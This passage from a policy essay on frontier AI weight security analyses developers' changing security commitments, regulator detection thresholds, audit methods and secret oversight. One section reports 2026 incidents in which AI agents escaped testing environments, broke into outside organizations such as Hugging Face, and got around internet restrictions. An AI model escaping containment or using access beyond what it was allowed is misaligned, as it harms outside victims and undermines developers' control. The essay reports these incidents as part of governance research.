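### New goals, with some delays

In return for dropping its firmer promises, Anthropic added ways for outsiders to follow its work. It now publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a section on weight security. If a report covers the most capable models and its public version omits important information, Anthropic must show an outside reviewer a nearly complete version. The company also publishes a "roadmap" of dated goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments.

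The roadmap describes Anthropic's progress on one of the costliest measures. In April 2026 the company began a project to study how its research would work under extreme security. In May it moved the deadline for the first phase from May 15 to September 30 so that staff could work on more ordinary security improvements. It also doubted that isolated networks, which RAND requires for SL5, would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much such security would reduce productivity, but had put little work into physical security. It planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future".

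Anthropic judged that it had broadly achieved the project's substantive aims. Outsiders cannot easily check this judgment, or whether the company meets its goal of completing a "strong majority" of a list of security improvements by July 2027, because the public roadmap leaves out sensitive details. Still, the company announced in May that it was postponing the first phase, and explained why.

| Anthropic's promise | What changed | Direction |
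|---|---|---|
| Maintain ASL-3 protection for weights | In effect since May 2025 | Kept, by its own account |
| Defend against insiders at ASL-3 | Excluded sophisticated and state-compromised insiders in May 2025 | Weakened |
| Pause if security is inadequate | Replaced in February 2026 by promises that depend on competitors | Made conditional |
| Reach SL4 for the most dangerous models | Became a recommendation for the industry | Weakened |
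| Report on risks and security goals | Added regular reports, dated goals and some outside review | Strengthened |

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The other two leading developers had made some of their promises conditional before Anthropic did. In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI promised tighter security against theft once a model reached a "high" level of risk. The April 2025 version kept a security requirement for such models but let OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

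Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 recommended security levels for different dangerous capabilities, ranging roughly from RAND's SL2 to SL4. This was more specific than OpenAI's framework, which did not tie its requirements to RAND's scale. But Google DeepMind added that its decision to adopt these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

Conditional promises can work when each company can see what the others do, as in the repeated games Scholz described. But if each developer waits for the others to adopt SL4, none of them will adopt it, even if they all keep their promises. Anthropic concluded that outside bodies with authority over all the leading developers would probably be the best way to carry out its recommendations. In its June proposal for legislation, Anthropic (2026) listed the theft of a model's weights as a "critical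 safety incident".

### The summer 2026 incidents

In summer 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal testing environments and in some cases hacked into outside systems, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Nobody is known to have stolen weights, but the incidents show how soon developers noticed and disclosed a serious security failure, and how they responded without a legal order.

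The best-known attack was on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI found only four days later that its own agents had probably been responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had broken into three organizations during badly configured tests going back to April, so some of the break-ins may have been more than three months old.

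Both companies then paused some of their work at their own expense. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after another agent got around internet restrictions, OpenAI paused more work on its most capable models. No regulator had ordered any of this, although European and American officials were already asking questions.

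These responses support the view that developers will act without a mandate, at least after a public failure. But while pausing training stops an agent from escaping during that training, it does little to stop a spy from copying a file. The companies also had an interest in how others understood the incidents. Thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a critic's complaint that Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration instead of the model's goals in a letter to Congress, which it later walked back.

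### The delay in November 2026

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks, a measure aimed directly at weight theft. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that the company postponed pre-training, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January, although CyberScoop describes this as a delayed release. Amodei had separately described delays to the release and internal use of other models.

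Anthropic wanted the time to improve the protection of its weights and the model's alignment. It set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and began moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic had this much to fix even though it had scored near the top for weight security two years earlier, but Amodei said other companies were using AI to find flaws on a similar scale.

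### Whether developers followed the threat, their rivals or the danger

If developers protect weights because they fear regulation, their promises should have become stronger when regulation looked likely and weaker when it did not.

| Date | What happened to regulation | Regulation looked | What developers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to October 2023 | Biden secured the commitments, then signed an executive order on AI | More likely | Anthropic published its first policy |
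| September 2024 | California's governor vetoed an AI safety bill | Less likely | Anthropic narrowed some promises in October |
| January 2025 | Trump rescinded Biden's order | Less likely | Google DeepMind and OpenAI made promises conditional by April; Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect in May |
| July to September 2025 | The EU published its Code, and California passed a transparency law | More likely | Most leading developers signed the Code |
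| December 2025 | Trump ordered federal action against state AI laws | Less likely | Anthropic dropped its unconditional pause in February |
| June 2026 | Trump signed an order for voluntary reviews | Less likely | Anthropic had postponed its extreme-security project in May |
| August to September 2026 | EU enforcement began, and House Democrats promised AI regulation | More likely | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work after the incidents |
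| November 2026 | Democrats won the House | More likely | Anthropic delayed training to protect its weights |

The pattern fits fairly well, with the main exception of ASL-3, which Anthropic introduced four months after Trump rescinded Biden's order. A more dangerous model explains that decision better than a threat of legislation does. The same may be true of the November delay, since Anthropic had activated part of its policy that month, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. But greater danger cannot by itself explain why Anthropic made its promise to pause conditional in February 2026, when models were more capable than ever.

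Anthropic blamed competition for that change. The threat of legislation may still have been a cause, because a law binding every developer would have removed the problem Anthropic described. Competition also does not explain why the company later gave up six weeks, even though Amodei said the leading American developers are often a few months apart. He said he wanted to encourage the rest of the industry to follow.

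Embarrassment probably explains why the summer pauses came so quickly. They began within weeks of the disclosures and dealt with the failures that had made the news. Amodei denied that any incident had prompted the November delay. Anthropic had also just sold shares to the public, so it had investors to reassure as well as legislators. Its shares were up 8 percent after the announcement, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, which cites the Financial Times. The company lost six weeks, but if investors approved of the delay, it may have cost less than its length suggests.

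The record is too small to separate these explanations. Four influences that can each be strong or weak make 16 combinations, but the table has only eight rows, most of them about Anthropic. Anthropic appears so often partly because it publishes more of its changes than other developers do, and a developer that quietly weakened its security would not appear at all. The developers also react to one another, so they are not independent cases. Rost (2026) had a similar problem comparing six ways of governing AI in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, and concluded that six cases could suggest patterns but not establish causes.

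A useful case would be a developer whose exposure to regulation changed while its models, competitors and reputation stayed the same. January 2027 is unlikely to provide one. Amodei has said that Anthropic may extend the delay if its security is still not good enough, but the new House takes office the same month.

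## Whether a regulator can tell that security has failed

A regulator can penalize a developer only for failures it knows about, and it may never learn that a model's weights have been stolen. This weakens any design in which officials escalate when a developer breaks its promises. Whether such a design can still work depends on what officials can check before a theft.

### Why a theft may leave no sign

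Copying the weights leaves the developer's products running as usual, and the thief doesn't have to publish or sell the copy. A foreign intelligence service would have good reason to keep the copy secret, since publishing it would prompt the developer to look for the weakness that allowed the theft.

The victims of many cyberattacks soon notice them, as Hugging Face did when OpenAI's agents broke in. But stolen model weights harm nobody outside the company until the thief uses them. Even then, if the thief uses them for a cyberattack, the victim may see the attack but not the model used to help plan it.

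If a foreign company releases a model about as capable as one that an American developer is guarding, the company may have stolen the weights, trained on the guarded model's answers, or developed its model independently. Test scores alone can't distinguish these explanations. Experts can compare the new model's weights with the original's only if the company publishes them, and any further training would have changed them.

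Distillation is common enough to explain many resemblances between models. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports Anthropic's accusation that three Chinese companies created more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. That is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might also reach. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign companies also buy records of conversations from legitimate accounts, so the developer may not see any suspicious customer. It also reports a claim that the American company Thinking Machines used a Chinese model to generate early training data, so a resemblance between two models does not establish which side copied.

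In November, a joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress in AI depends on capabilities extracted from American models. If that is right, a Chinese company that had stolen weights could pass off the resulting model as a product of distillation, which American officials already expect.

### How the known cases came to light

The public knows of few cases in which anyone has stolen model weights, as Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, reports. One clear leak and several related cases came to light in different ways:

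- In January 2024, someone posted the weights of a model called Miqu on the message board 4chan. Users suspected that it came from the French developer Mistral, according to VentureBeat. Mistral's chief executive then confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked copy of an old model.
- In May 2026, hackers threatened to publish 450 repositories of Mistral's source code and training data unless someone bought them. This comes from an AI-generated summary, OECD's *Mistral AI Source Code Stolen in Major Data Breach* (2026), which adds that Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems were unaffected.
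- The Google engineer convicted in January 2026 had uploaded more than 2,000 pages of trade secrets to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Justice Department. Prosecutors first charged him in March 2024.
- OpenAI found the recorder in its conference room on September 30, 2026, about two days after someone plugged it into a television. The News International's *FBI arrests OpenAI engineer accused of planting hidden recording device in office* reports that the company used its own AI models to help trace the device to the engineer. Early forensic reviews found no sign that he had taken weights, and the charges remain unproven.
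- In 2025, a former Mistral employee alleged that the company had secretly trained a model on the outputs of the Chinese developer DeepSeek and presented it as its own achievement. OECD's *Mistral Accused of Misleading AI Model Origins and Benchmark Results* (2025) records the allegation, not proof of it.

Of these cases, only the Miqu leak involved model weights, and it was discovered because the files were on a public website. An audit of Mistral's own servers might have missed it, since the leak came from a customer. In the other Mistral cases, hackers wanted money or a former employee spoke out, and at OpenAI there was a physical object to find. A spy who copies the weights and keeps quiet gives investigators none of these clues.

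The short list is therefore weak evidence that theft is rare. If each quiet theft had a one in five chance of coming to light, there would be a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) that the public would learn of none of five such thefts. But the lack of evidence doesn't show that theft is common either. Weights are large files, and developers have commercial reasons to guard them.

On September 30, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Musk's company for data on every known attempt to gain illegal access to their weights. Complete answers would give Congress a better record than the public has, but they would cover only the attempts the companies had noticed.

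### How often the regulator has to notice

In the earlier repeated-game example, the regulator always detected evasion. Suppose instead that it detects a developer's evasion with probability *q* in each period, and that cooperation ends for good once it does. The payoffs are still 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for evading a trusting regulator and 1 once cooperation ends, and *w* is again the discount factor.

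If *V* is the value of evading for as long as possible, then:

*V* = 5 + *w* [(1 − *q*)*V* + *q* / (1 − *w*)]

The developer gets 5 now. By the next period, either the regulator has noticed nothing and the developer is in the same position as before, or it has noticed and the developer gets 1 in every period from then on. Solving for *V* gives:

*V* = [5 + *wq* / (1 − *w*)] / (1 − *w* + *wq*)

Permanent cooperation is worth 3 / (1 − *w*). It is at least as good as evasion when 3(1 − *w* + *wq*) ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *wq*, which simplifies to:

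*q* ≥ (1 − *w*) / *w*

With a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is 0.1 / 0.9, or 1/9. The developer therefore does better by evading whenever the regulator has less than about an 11 percent chance of noticing the lapse in each period. Cooperation is worth 30 to this developer, while evasion is worth 37.6 if the chance is 5 percent and 24.3 if it is 20 percent.

| Developer's discount factor | Lowest chance of noticing that sustains cooperation |
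|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.64 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 100% |

A regulator could keep a patient developer honest by noticing only 11 percent of lapses each year, but a less patient developer requires a higher detection rate. At a discount factor of 0.8, Scholz's yearly figure for an average industrial company, the regulator has to notice a quarter of lapses each year.

Harsher penalties can make up for a lower chance that the regulator notices a failure, as long as that chance is above zero. At a discount factor of 0.9, lowering the payoff after cooperation ends from 1 to −3 reduces the threshold to 1/27, or about 4 percent. If the regulator had only a 1 percent chance of noticing, the developer would have to lose about 22 in every later period, compared with 2 in the original example.

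The regulator can also make the opposite mistake and punish a developer that has kept its promises. Suppose this happens with probability *e* in each period. Cooperation then brings the developer 2 a period more than hostility until the regulator makes a mistake, and evasion brings 4 more until the regulator notices. Their values above permanent hostility are 2 / (1 − *w* + *we*) and 4 / (1 − *w* + *wq*), so the developer cooperates when:

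*q* ≥ (1 − *w*) / *w* + 2*e*

Each percentage point of false accusations raises the share of lapses the regulator must notice by two points. If the regulator wrongly ended cooperation with 5 percent of honest developers a year, it would have to notice 21 percent of lapses, up from 11 percent with no false accusations.

Below the threshold, an enforcement pyramid stops working even if the regulator has every sanction it wants. A developer that evades quietly looks cooperative, so the regulator keeps advising it. The regulator also has trouble moving back down the pyramid because it can't tell whether a penalized developer has reformed.

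A regulator that escalated after every reported intrusion would mostly punish careful companies, because a developer with good monitoring will find more intrusions than one that hardly looks. It would do better to treat prompt reports leniently and to treat missing records as a breach in their own right.

### Why lapses are easier to find than thefts

A lapse is a missing or weakened protection. For example, a company may have gone a year without reviewing who has access to the weights. A lapse may never lead to a theft. But unlike a theft, which may be over before anyone looks, it can last for months, so an inspector who arrives in June can find a control that engineers switched off in March.

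A regulator that waits for thefts to reveal weak security will usually detect it too rarely to deter it. In the invented figures used earlier, a developer that can stop only opportunists has a 10 percent chance of a theft each year. Even if every theft came to light, the regulator would learn of the weakness slightly too rarely to deter a developer with a discount factor of 0.9. If only one theft in five came to light, the regulator's chance of noticing would fall to 2 percent a year.

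Thefts are also poor evidence of which developers have broken their promises. In the same example, a developer that can stop most state operations still has a 2 percent yearly chance of theft, compared with 4 percent for one that can stop only criminals and insiders. Suppose half of developers have kept the stronger defenses they promised and half have lapsed to the weaker level. A theft raises the chance that its victim had lapsed from 50 to 67 percent, so a regulator that punished the victim would have a one-in-three chance of punishing a developer that had kept its promise. A year without a theft lowers the chance of a lapse from 50 to 49.5 percent. Ten years without one lower it only to 45 percent, even if the regulator would have detected every theft.

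### What officials can check instead

| Method | What officials can learn | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Audit of documents | Whether the developer has a plan, named people to carry it out and kept records | Protections that exist only on paper |
| Inspection | Whether protections are in place on the day | Changes after the visit, and anything the inspector did not examine |
| Independent penetration test | Whether a skilled team can get in | Methods the team did not try or could not legally use |
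| Logs of large outbound transfers | Whether a large amount of data left through a monitored connection | Slow copying, and copies that leave another way |
| Staff reports | Where daily practice differs from the plan | Problems that staff do not know about or are afraid to report |
| Marked decoy files | Whether someone has touched a file that nobody needed to open | A thief who takes only the real weights |
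| Intelligence on foreign services | Whether a foreign service wants the weights or already has them | Thieves whom the agencies are not watching |

Document audits are the cheapest method, but a company can easily prepare for them. American health regulators at first relied mainly on organizations' self-assessments. When officials began auditing a sample, they found that many lacked basic safeguards for electronic records, according to Mitch and colleagues. In 2024, however, the health department's inspector general found the audits too narrow to assess how well the records were protected. Audits also go out of date when engineers change the system. Desai points to a new assurance service for AI agents that repeats its technical tests every quarter, which would catch a lapse sooner than a yearly audit.

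Inspectors can compare the documents with what staff actually do. If an inspector examines 10 of a developer's 100 security controls at random each year and one has lapsed, the chance of finding it that year is 10 percent, just below the threshold. Examining 12 would be enough to reach it. If three controls had lapsed, examining 10 would give a 27 percent chance of finding at least one. These figures assume that the inspector recognizes a lapse and that the developer does not know which controls the inspector will choose.

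Because there are so few frontier developers, a regulator could inspect them all and use their incident reports to decide where to look most closely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already does this with plant operators, sending inspectors where serious or repeated problems occur.

Penetration tests come closer to measuring resistance to theft. If the testers reach the weights, the developer can hardly argue that its defenses are adequate. A failed attempt is harder to interpret. Even if each attempt had a 26 percent chance of success, ten independent attempts would all fail about 5 percent of the time, so ten failures don't rule out defenses that weak. Testers also work for a limited time and can't bribe or threaten employees, as a foreign intelligence service might. In the strictest scheme that Mitch and colleagues describe, government teams carry out penetration tests separately from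 the audits, so that one group's mistakes don't determine the whole result.

Transfer logs are better at revealing the theft of model weights than of most other secrets, because weights take up so much space. The documents the Google engineer took would be tiny by comparison. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) argues that monitoring forces a thief either to risk detection or to copy so slowly that the model may lose its value before the copy is complete. The logs are useful only if an intruder or a dishonest administrator can't alter them, so a regulator could require the developer to store a copy where its administrators can't access it.

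Staff can tell a regulator things that no outsider would know to ask about. An engineer may know, for example, that colleagues share an account meant for one person. But an insider who is stealing the weights won't report it. A former employee may also be mistaken or hold a grudge, so officials need to check a report before they penalize anyone.

Decoy files produce few false alarms, because staff have no ordinary reason to open them. Developers can also mark the real copies they give to customers, as Mistral did with the model that leaked. A mark may help to trace a copy once it appears, but it doesn't help if the thief keeps the copy hidden.

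Government intelligence is the only method in the table that can detect a theft by observing the thief. An agency watching a foreign service might learn that the service has a model's weights even if the developer has noticed nothing. The September warning about distillation, which identified the companies involved, suggests what agencies can contribute. But an agency may refuse to let a regulator use what it knows, because a penalty could reveal the source.

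Officials can combine individually weak methods. If three independent checks each have a 5 percent chance of revealing a lapse in a year, together they have a 14 percent chance (1 − 0.95³), which passes the threshold. The gain disappears if all three rely on the same developer documents, because one false entry could then make all three miss the lapse.

### Whether passing an audit shows that a developer could stop a state

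Supporters of co-regulation can reply that regulators don't need to detect thefts, since management-based regulation exists for cases where officials can't easily measure the result. The game partly supports them, because an inspector who examines 12 of 100 controls can deter a patient developer from dropping one, even if nobody ever learns whether a foreign service has tried to steal the weights.

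This answer covers only whether a developer has kept its promises. A state attacker will look for whatever the promises left out, and even a strict standard can cover only the attacks its writers know about. Mitch and colleagues note that where a standard gives companies flexibility, auditors have to judge for themselves how much security is enough.

Passing an audit may be only weak evidence that a developer could stop a state operation. Suppose, using invented figures, that 30 percent of developers could stop one and that all of them pass. Suppose 60 percent of the rest also pass. Then 72 percent of all developers pass, made up of the 30 percent that could stop a state operation and 42 percent that could not. A pass therefore raises the chance that a developer could stop one from 30 to about 42 percent, while a failure lowers it to zero.

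Audits are therefore better at finding weak developers than at identifying those strong enough to stop a state. A regulator can reasonably demand repairs or impose a fine after a failed audit. But if a foreign intelligence service badly wants a developer's model, the regulator should have people with comparable skills try to break in before it relies on a passed audit. Suppose, in the example, that such a team broke into 80 percent of the weak developers that had passed the audit and none of the strong ones. A developer that survived both the audit and the test would then have a 78 percent chance of being able to stop a state.

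### How to find out whether audits predict security

A useful study would compare audit results with the results of attempted break-ins. Auditors could grade a set of systems, and a separate team that had not seen the grades could then try to break into them, spending the same time and resources on each. If the team got into the systems that passed about as often as those that failed, the audits would have little value as evidence of security.

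Such a study needs more systems than there are frontier developers. Suppose testers broke into 8 of 10 systems that had failed the audit and 4 of 10 that had passed. If audits predicted nothing, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 17 percent of the time. With twice as many systems and the same break-in rates, that figure would fall to about 2 percent. Researchers could find enough systems by testing several separate ones at each developer and including cloud companies that store weights, although systems run by the same staff are likely to share weaknesses.

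Defense contractors offer a larger sample, since many are moving from self-assessment to outside certification. Researchers could track successful break-ins at contractors before and after they are certified, and compare them with break-ins at similar contractors that certify later. Counting only reported break-ins could mislead researchers, because certified contractors may monitor better and discover more, so testers would need to try to break into both groups in the same way.

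Even a well-run study of this kind would show only whether audits predict how well companies resist the testers. To learn whether audits also predict resistance to a foreign state, intelligence agencies would have to compare audit results with what they know about foreign services' attempts to infiltrate companies, including failed ones.

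## Whether secret cooperation can be overseen

The results of such a comparison would be classified, so outsiders would have to trust the agencies' account of them. Some cooperation is already secret, including the White House's work with AI companies on the safety measures that Tucker reported. Co-regulation depends on outsiders noticing when a company or its regulator fails, so secrecy can weaken it even if everyone involved is honest.

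### What secrecy removes and what it leaves

Several kinds of secrecy apply to model weights. Governments classify information whose release could damage national security, and can prosecute people who reveal it. Companies keep trade secrets from rivals. Both also practice operational security, which means keeping attackers from learning how the defenses work.

| What co-regulation needs | Lost to classification | Lost to trade secrecy | Lost to operational security | What can remain |
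|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published standards | Rules based on intelligence about particular attackers | Rules that would reveal one company's design | Exact settings, such as the transfer size that triggers an alarm | The duty, and the kind of attacker to stop |
| Comparable audit results | Results of tests that use secret government methods | Descriptions of each developer's systems | Weaknesses that nobody has repaired yet | Grades on a common scale for cleared readers |
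| Publicity as a sanction | Findings that rely on intelligence | Very little, since embarrassment is not a trade secret | The nature of the failure until the repair | The company's name, the missed deadline and the penalty |
| Third parties with standing | Access for anyone without a clearance | Access for anyone who has not promised confidentiality | The full account of the defenses | A cleared representative |
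| Proof that rivals comply | Rivals' results in government tests | Rivals' methods and costs | Where rivals are weak | A pass or fail from a shared auditor |

Secrecy affects standards the least, because standards such as RAND's security levels and the EU's Code are public and don't describe any particular company's defenses. It is a bigger problem for tools that rely on publicity. Mitch and colleagues include public disclosure of noncompliance in two of their three compliance schemes and a public registry of certified companies in one, and neither tool works if the results are secret.

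*Secret Law* (2018) proposes a way to distinguish "essentially benign" secret law from the "especially odious", and finds that American law gives the executive branch enormous discretion to keep both secret. In model-weight security, a secret instruction on how to configure a security chip would be fairly harmless, but a secret exemption from a published duty would be much worse, because the public would believe that the developer was meeting a standard it did not have to meet.

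### Good reasons for secrecy and convenient ones

A published weakness helps an attacker until the developer fixes it. Intelligence agencies also have to protect their sources, because a foreign service that learns how an agency discovered its plans will cut off the source. These are good reasons for secrecy, but officials can also give them to hide something else.

*Secrecy Surrogates* (Deeks, 2020) lists four ways governments misuse secrecy. They can hide illegal acts, bad or controversial decisions, and poor intelligence work, and can avoid having to defend a decision in public. A weight-security regulator would be most tempted to hide its own leniency. Suppose it gave a developer a third extension on a deadline for isolating its weights. The developer would want to keep this quiet to protect its reputation, and the regulator would want to avoid questions about why it had not fined the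 developer.

One way to tell the reasons for secrecy apart is to ask whether a fact would still help a thief after the weakness is fixed. The location of an unguarded server would not help once guards were in place, so the regulator could publish it later. An informant's name would have to stay secret much longer. Facts about the regulator itself, such as how many inspections it missed, seldom help a thief much at any time.

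### Capture and threats that nobody sees

Secrecy makes regulatory capture more likely because fewer people can notice it. If only the regulator and the developer can read an audit, nobody else can distinguish a sensible extension from a favor. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a public-interest group to take part in oversight for this reason. Few people could fill that role in frontier AI security, because a reviewer would need both a security clearance and technical knowledge. An agency that controls clearances could also delay granting one to a persistent critic.

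Secret penalties also fail to warn other companies. In the earlier examples, a developer could save $90 million a year by dropping its security measures, and the maximum fine was $600 million. It will keep the measures if it thinks the yearly chance of that fine is at least 15 percent (90/600). Suppose it puts the chance at 10 percent but would raise its estimate to 20 percent if it learned that the regulator had fined a rival. It would keep the measures after a public fine but drop them after a secret one, because its estimate would still be 10 percent.

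The regulator could tell the other developers about the fine in confidence, but they might not believe it, since a regulator that had fined nobody would also have reason to say it had. A shared auditor would be more convincing, and could also tell each developer whether its rivals had passed. That matters when a developer has promised, as Anthropic has, to match competitors' protections. INPO does something similar in the nuclear industry by privately showing chief executives one another's ratings.

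### The cleared specialists who examined Huawei

Britain has tried putting cleared specialists inside a company. In 2010 the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei opened a centre in Oxfordshire to examine the security of products it sold to British networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff there needed the same clearance as members of Britain's intelligence services. The accounting firm Ernst & Young audited whether the centre could work independently of Huawei's headquarters. An oversight board reported on the centre every year from 2014. The head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chaired the board, a Huawei executive was deputy chair, and the other members came from government and the telecommunications industry.

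The HCSEC Oversight Board did not always reassure the public. In *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), it concluded that the centre had provided assurance that any risks to national security had been "sufficiently mitigated". In *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2018 Annual Report* (2018), it could give only "limited assurance". It repeated this in *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020* (2020), which described serious and systematic defects in how Huawei wrote software. All the members, including Huawei's executive, agreed to the 2020 report and decided that it needed no confidential annex.

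This is good evidence that people with privileged access can give the public an unwelcome verdict. They were less successful at getting the problems fixed. The board judged Huawei's repair plans inadequate and found only limited progress a year after raising the problems. After new American sanctions, the British government decided in July 2020 to remove Huawei from the country's 5G networks, but the board had no input into that decision.

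Governments may also be more candid about a foreign company than about one of their own. British officials had been managing the risks from Huawei's equipment for 16 years and had little reason to protect the company's reputation. American officials who regard a developer as a national asset might be less candid about it. The centre also examined products, and describing badly written software in general terms reveals less than describing the defenses around a file.

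### The inspectors of cleared contractors

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) inspects companies that hold classified information, which is closer to inspecting companies that hold model weights. It rates each company's security, sets deadlines for repairs and can revoke a facility's clearance. According to DCSA's *Security Review & Rating Process*, this work is meant to assure the government bodies that award contracts. It is not meant to inform the public, and federal regulations bar contractors from using their clearance in advertising. A company with excellent security therefore gets less credit from its other customers than it might.

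DCSA's main problem has been a shortage of inspectors. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), an audit for Congress, reports that the agency oversees more than 12,500 facilities and completed 4,634 reviews in the 2025 fiscal year. In 2023 it completed only about a third of the required reviews. Officials told GAO that they found 1.5 to 2.5 times as many vulnerabilities for each year a review was delayed. Contractors reported most of the 815 security violations on record in 2025, so the agency depends heavily on their honesty.

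These weaknesses date back to at least 2004, when GAO's *Industrial Security* found that DCSA's predecessor could not give agencies adequate assurance about its oversight. In 2018 the predecessor told Congress that it could not review about 60 percent of cleared facilities, according to HSToday's *DOD's Defense Security Service Should Address Challenges as New Approach Is Piloted*. DCSA asked for several hundred more staff in 2023, but by September 2025 the Pentagon office responsible had adopted none of its proposals, citing a lack of data and clear requirements. The agency did add 76 people in 2025, though more than half went to headquarters.

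A regulator of frontier developers would have far fewer companies to cover than DCSA, which had 329 field staff in 2025, or about one for every 38 facilities. GAO's audits are also a useful precedent because they showed the public how well a secretive inspection program worked without identifying any contractor. They even disclosed that the agency had the resources to properly oversee only 25 to 30 percent of companies. If the government can publish that about the protection of classified information, a weight-security regulator could hardly claim that its own inspection rate had to stay secret.

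### Committees and inspectors general

Congress created its two intelligence committees in the 1970s, after investigations exposed abuses by US intelligence agencies. Their members can read secrets on voters' behalf. In *Whose Secrets?*, the legal scholar Josh Chafetz (2013) argues that Congress should have a larger role in decisions about secrecy, because the public elects its members and the Constitution protects them from punishment by the executive or the courts for what they say in Congress. Senator Mike Gravel relied on that protection in 1971 when he read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a subcommittee hearing.

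Gravel's case is unusual, and members who know a secret often can't do much with it. In 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to the vice president that he could not properly evaluate a secret surveillance program because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and secrecy rules kept him from consulting his staff. Most Americans learned of the program from *The New York Times* two years later. A senator who had to judge a developer's network design alone would have much the same problem as Rockefeller. Deeks adds that committees often lack strong incentives to challenge the executive on national security.

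Inspectors general are better placed to catch a lenient regulator because they examine agencies from inside, as they did with security oversight at the Defense Department and the health department. They can also bring a whistleblower's complaint to Congress. In 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies brought Congress a complaint about President Trump's call with Ukraine's president, after White House officials had moved the transcript to a highly classified computer system. Deeks counts this as a success but notes that the process rarely works as intended.

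An official who thought a colleague was going easy on a developer would have good reason to hesitate before reporting it, because whistleblowers take a considerable risk. The Cato Institute's *Government Transparency* points out that the law creating that inspector general's office forbids only the inspector general to reveal a whistleblower's identity, so another official, even the president, could do so. Cato favors limited government, but its complaint is about the wording of the statute, which anyone can check.

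### Public summaries, secret annexes and the European rules

A regulator can split a report into a public summary and an annex for people with clearances. Congress does this with its yearly intelligence laws, which leave detailed budgets in a classified annex. The summary might give the developer's grade, the date of the test and any missed deadlines, while the annex would describe how the testers got in. The public cannot tell whether the summary is fair, so someone who has read the annex and does not work for the regulator, such as an inspector general, should confirm that it is.

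Leaving out names protects companies only when there are many of them. Nobody could identify a contractor from DCSA's total of 815 violations. But if a summary reported that one of five frontier developers had failed a test, the other four could announce that they had passed, revealing which one had failed. One remedy, modeled on the American ban on advertising a clearance, would be to forbid developers to publicize their results until the one that failed has fixed the problem.

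The EU relies on confidentiality instead of clearances. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, officials who receive a developer's information must respect its trade secrets and protect the information with adequate cybersecurity. This protection matters because the AI Office will hold descriptions of several leading developers' defenses, which makes it a target. In the Code, Samwald and colleagues also ask developers to pass on any reports from outside security reviewers, who still decide whether to publish their findings. These reviewers must be financially independent of the developer, a stricter condition than any in the White House Accord.

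The public receives much less information. Developers publish summaries only where needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove anything that would weaken their defenses or reveal sensitive commercial information. The commercial exception is broad enough to let developers withhold some information simply because secrecy suits them. The Code requires developers to keep certain records for ten years, which could help a later inquiry, but these records cover measures against misuse, not those that protect model weights. The AI Office's enforcement powers are still too new for anyone to know whether confidentiality has made developers more candid or the office more lenient.

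### Whether cleared insiders can stand in for the public

Some scholars think people with access to secrets can provide oversight on the public's behalf. Chafetz trusts elected representatives to do this. Deeks is less confident about Congress but argues that technology companies, state governments and foreign allies can also check the executive, because they know a good deal about the threats and the executive needs their help. Rost lends this view some support. He separates opacity caused by trade secrecy, which disclosure can remove, from cases where even an expert with full access could not judge the system. The opacity of a developer's access controls is mostly of the first kind, since a skilled reviewer who could see the controls would understand them.

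Deeks was writing mainly about governments that go too far. Companies have good reason to resist such governments, but little reason to complain about a lenient regulator. Allies are more promising as a check on leniency, because a model stolen in California could also harm people in Britain or Germany. But they would see only what the American government chose to share.

Opponents reply that insiders come to share the outlook of the people they watch, and that a secret warning is easy to ignore. They also value public explanations for their own sake. Deeks explains in *Secret Reason-Giving* that public explanations have practical benefits too, since officials who must give them tend to make better decisions and abuse their power less. A regulator could keep part of these benefits by writing down its reasons whenever it decides not to penalize a developer and showing them to an inspector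 general. But this would not satisfy someone who accepts Rost's test of legitimacy, which requires that the people bound by a decision be able to assess the reasons for it. Evidence about how well insiders perform cannot settle that part of the dispute.

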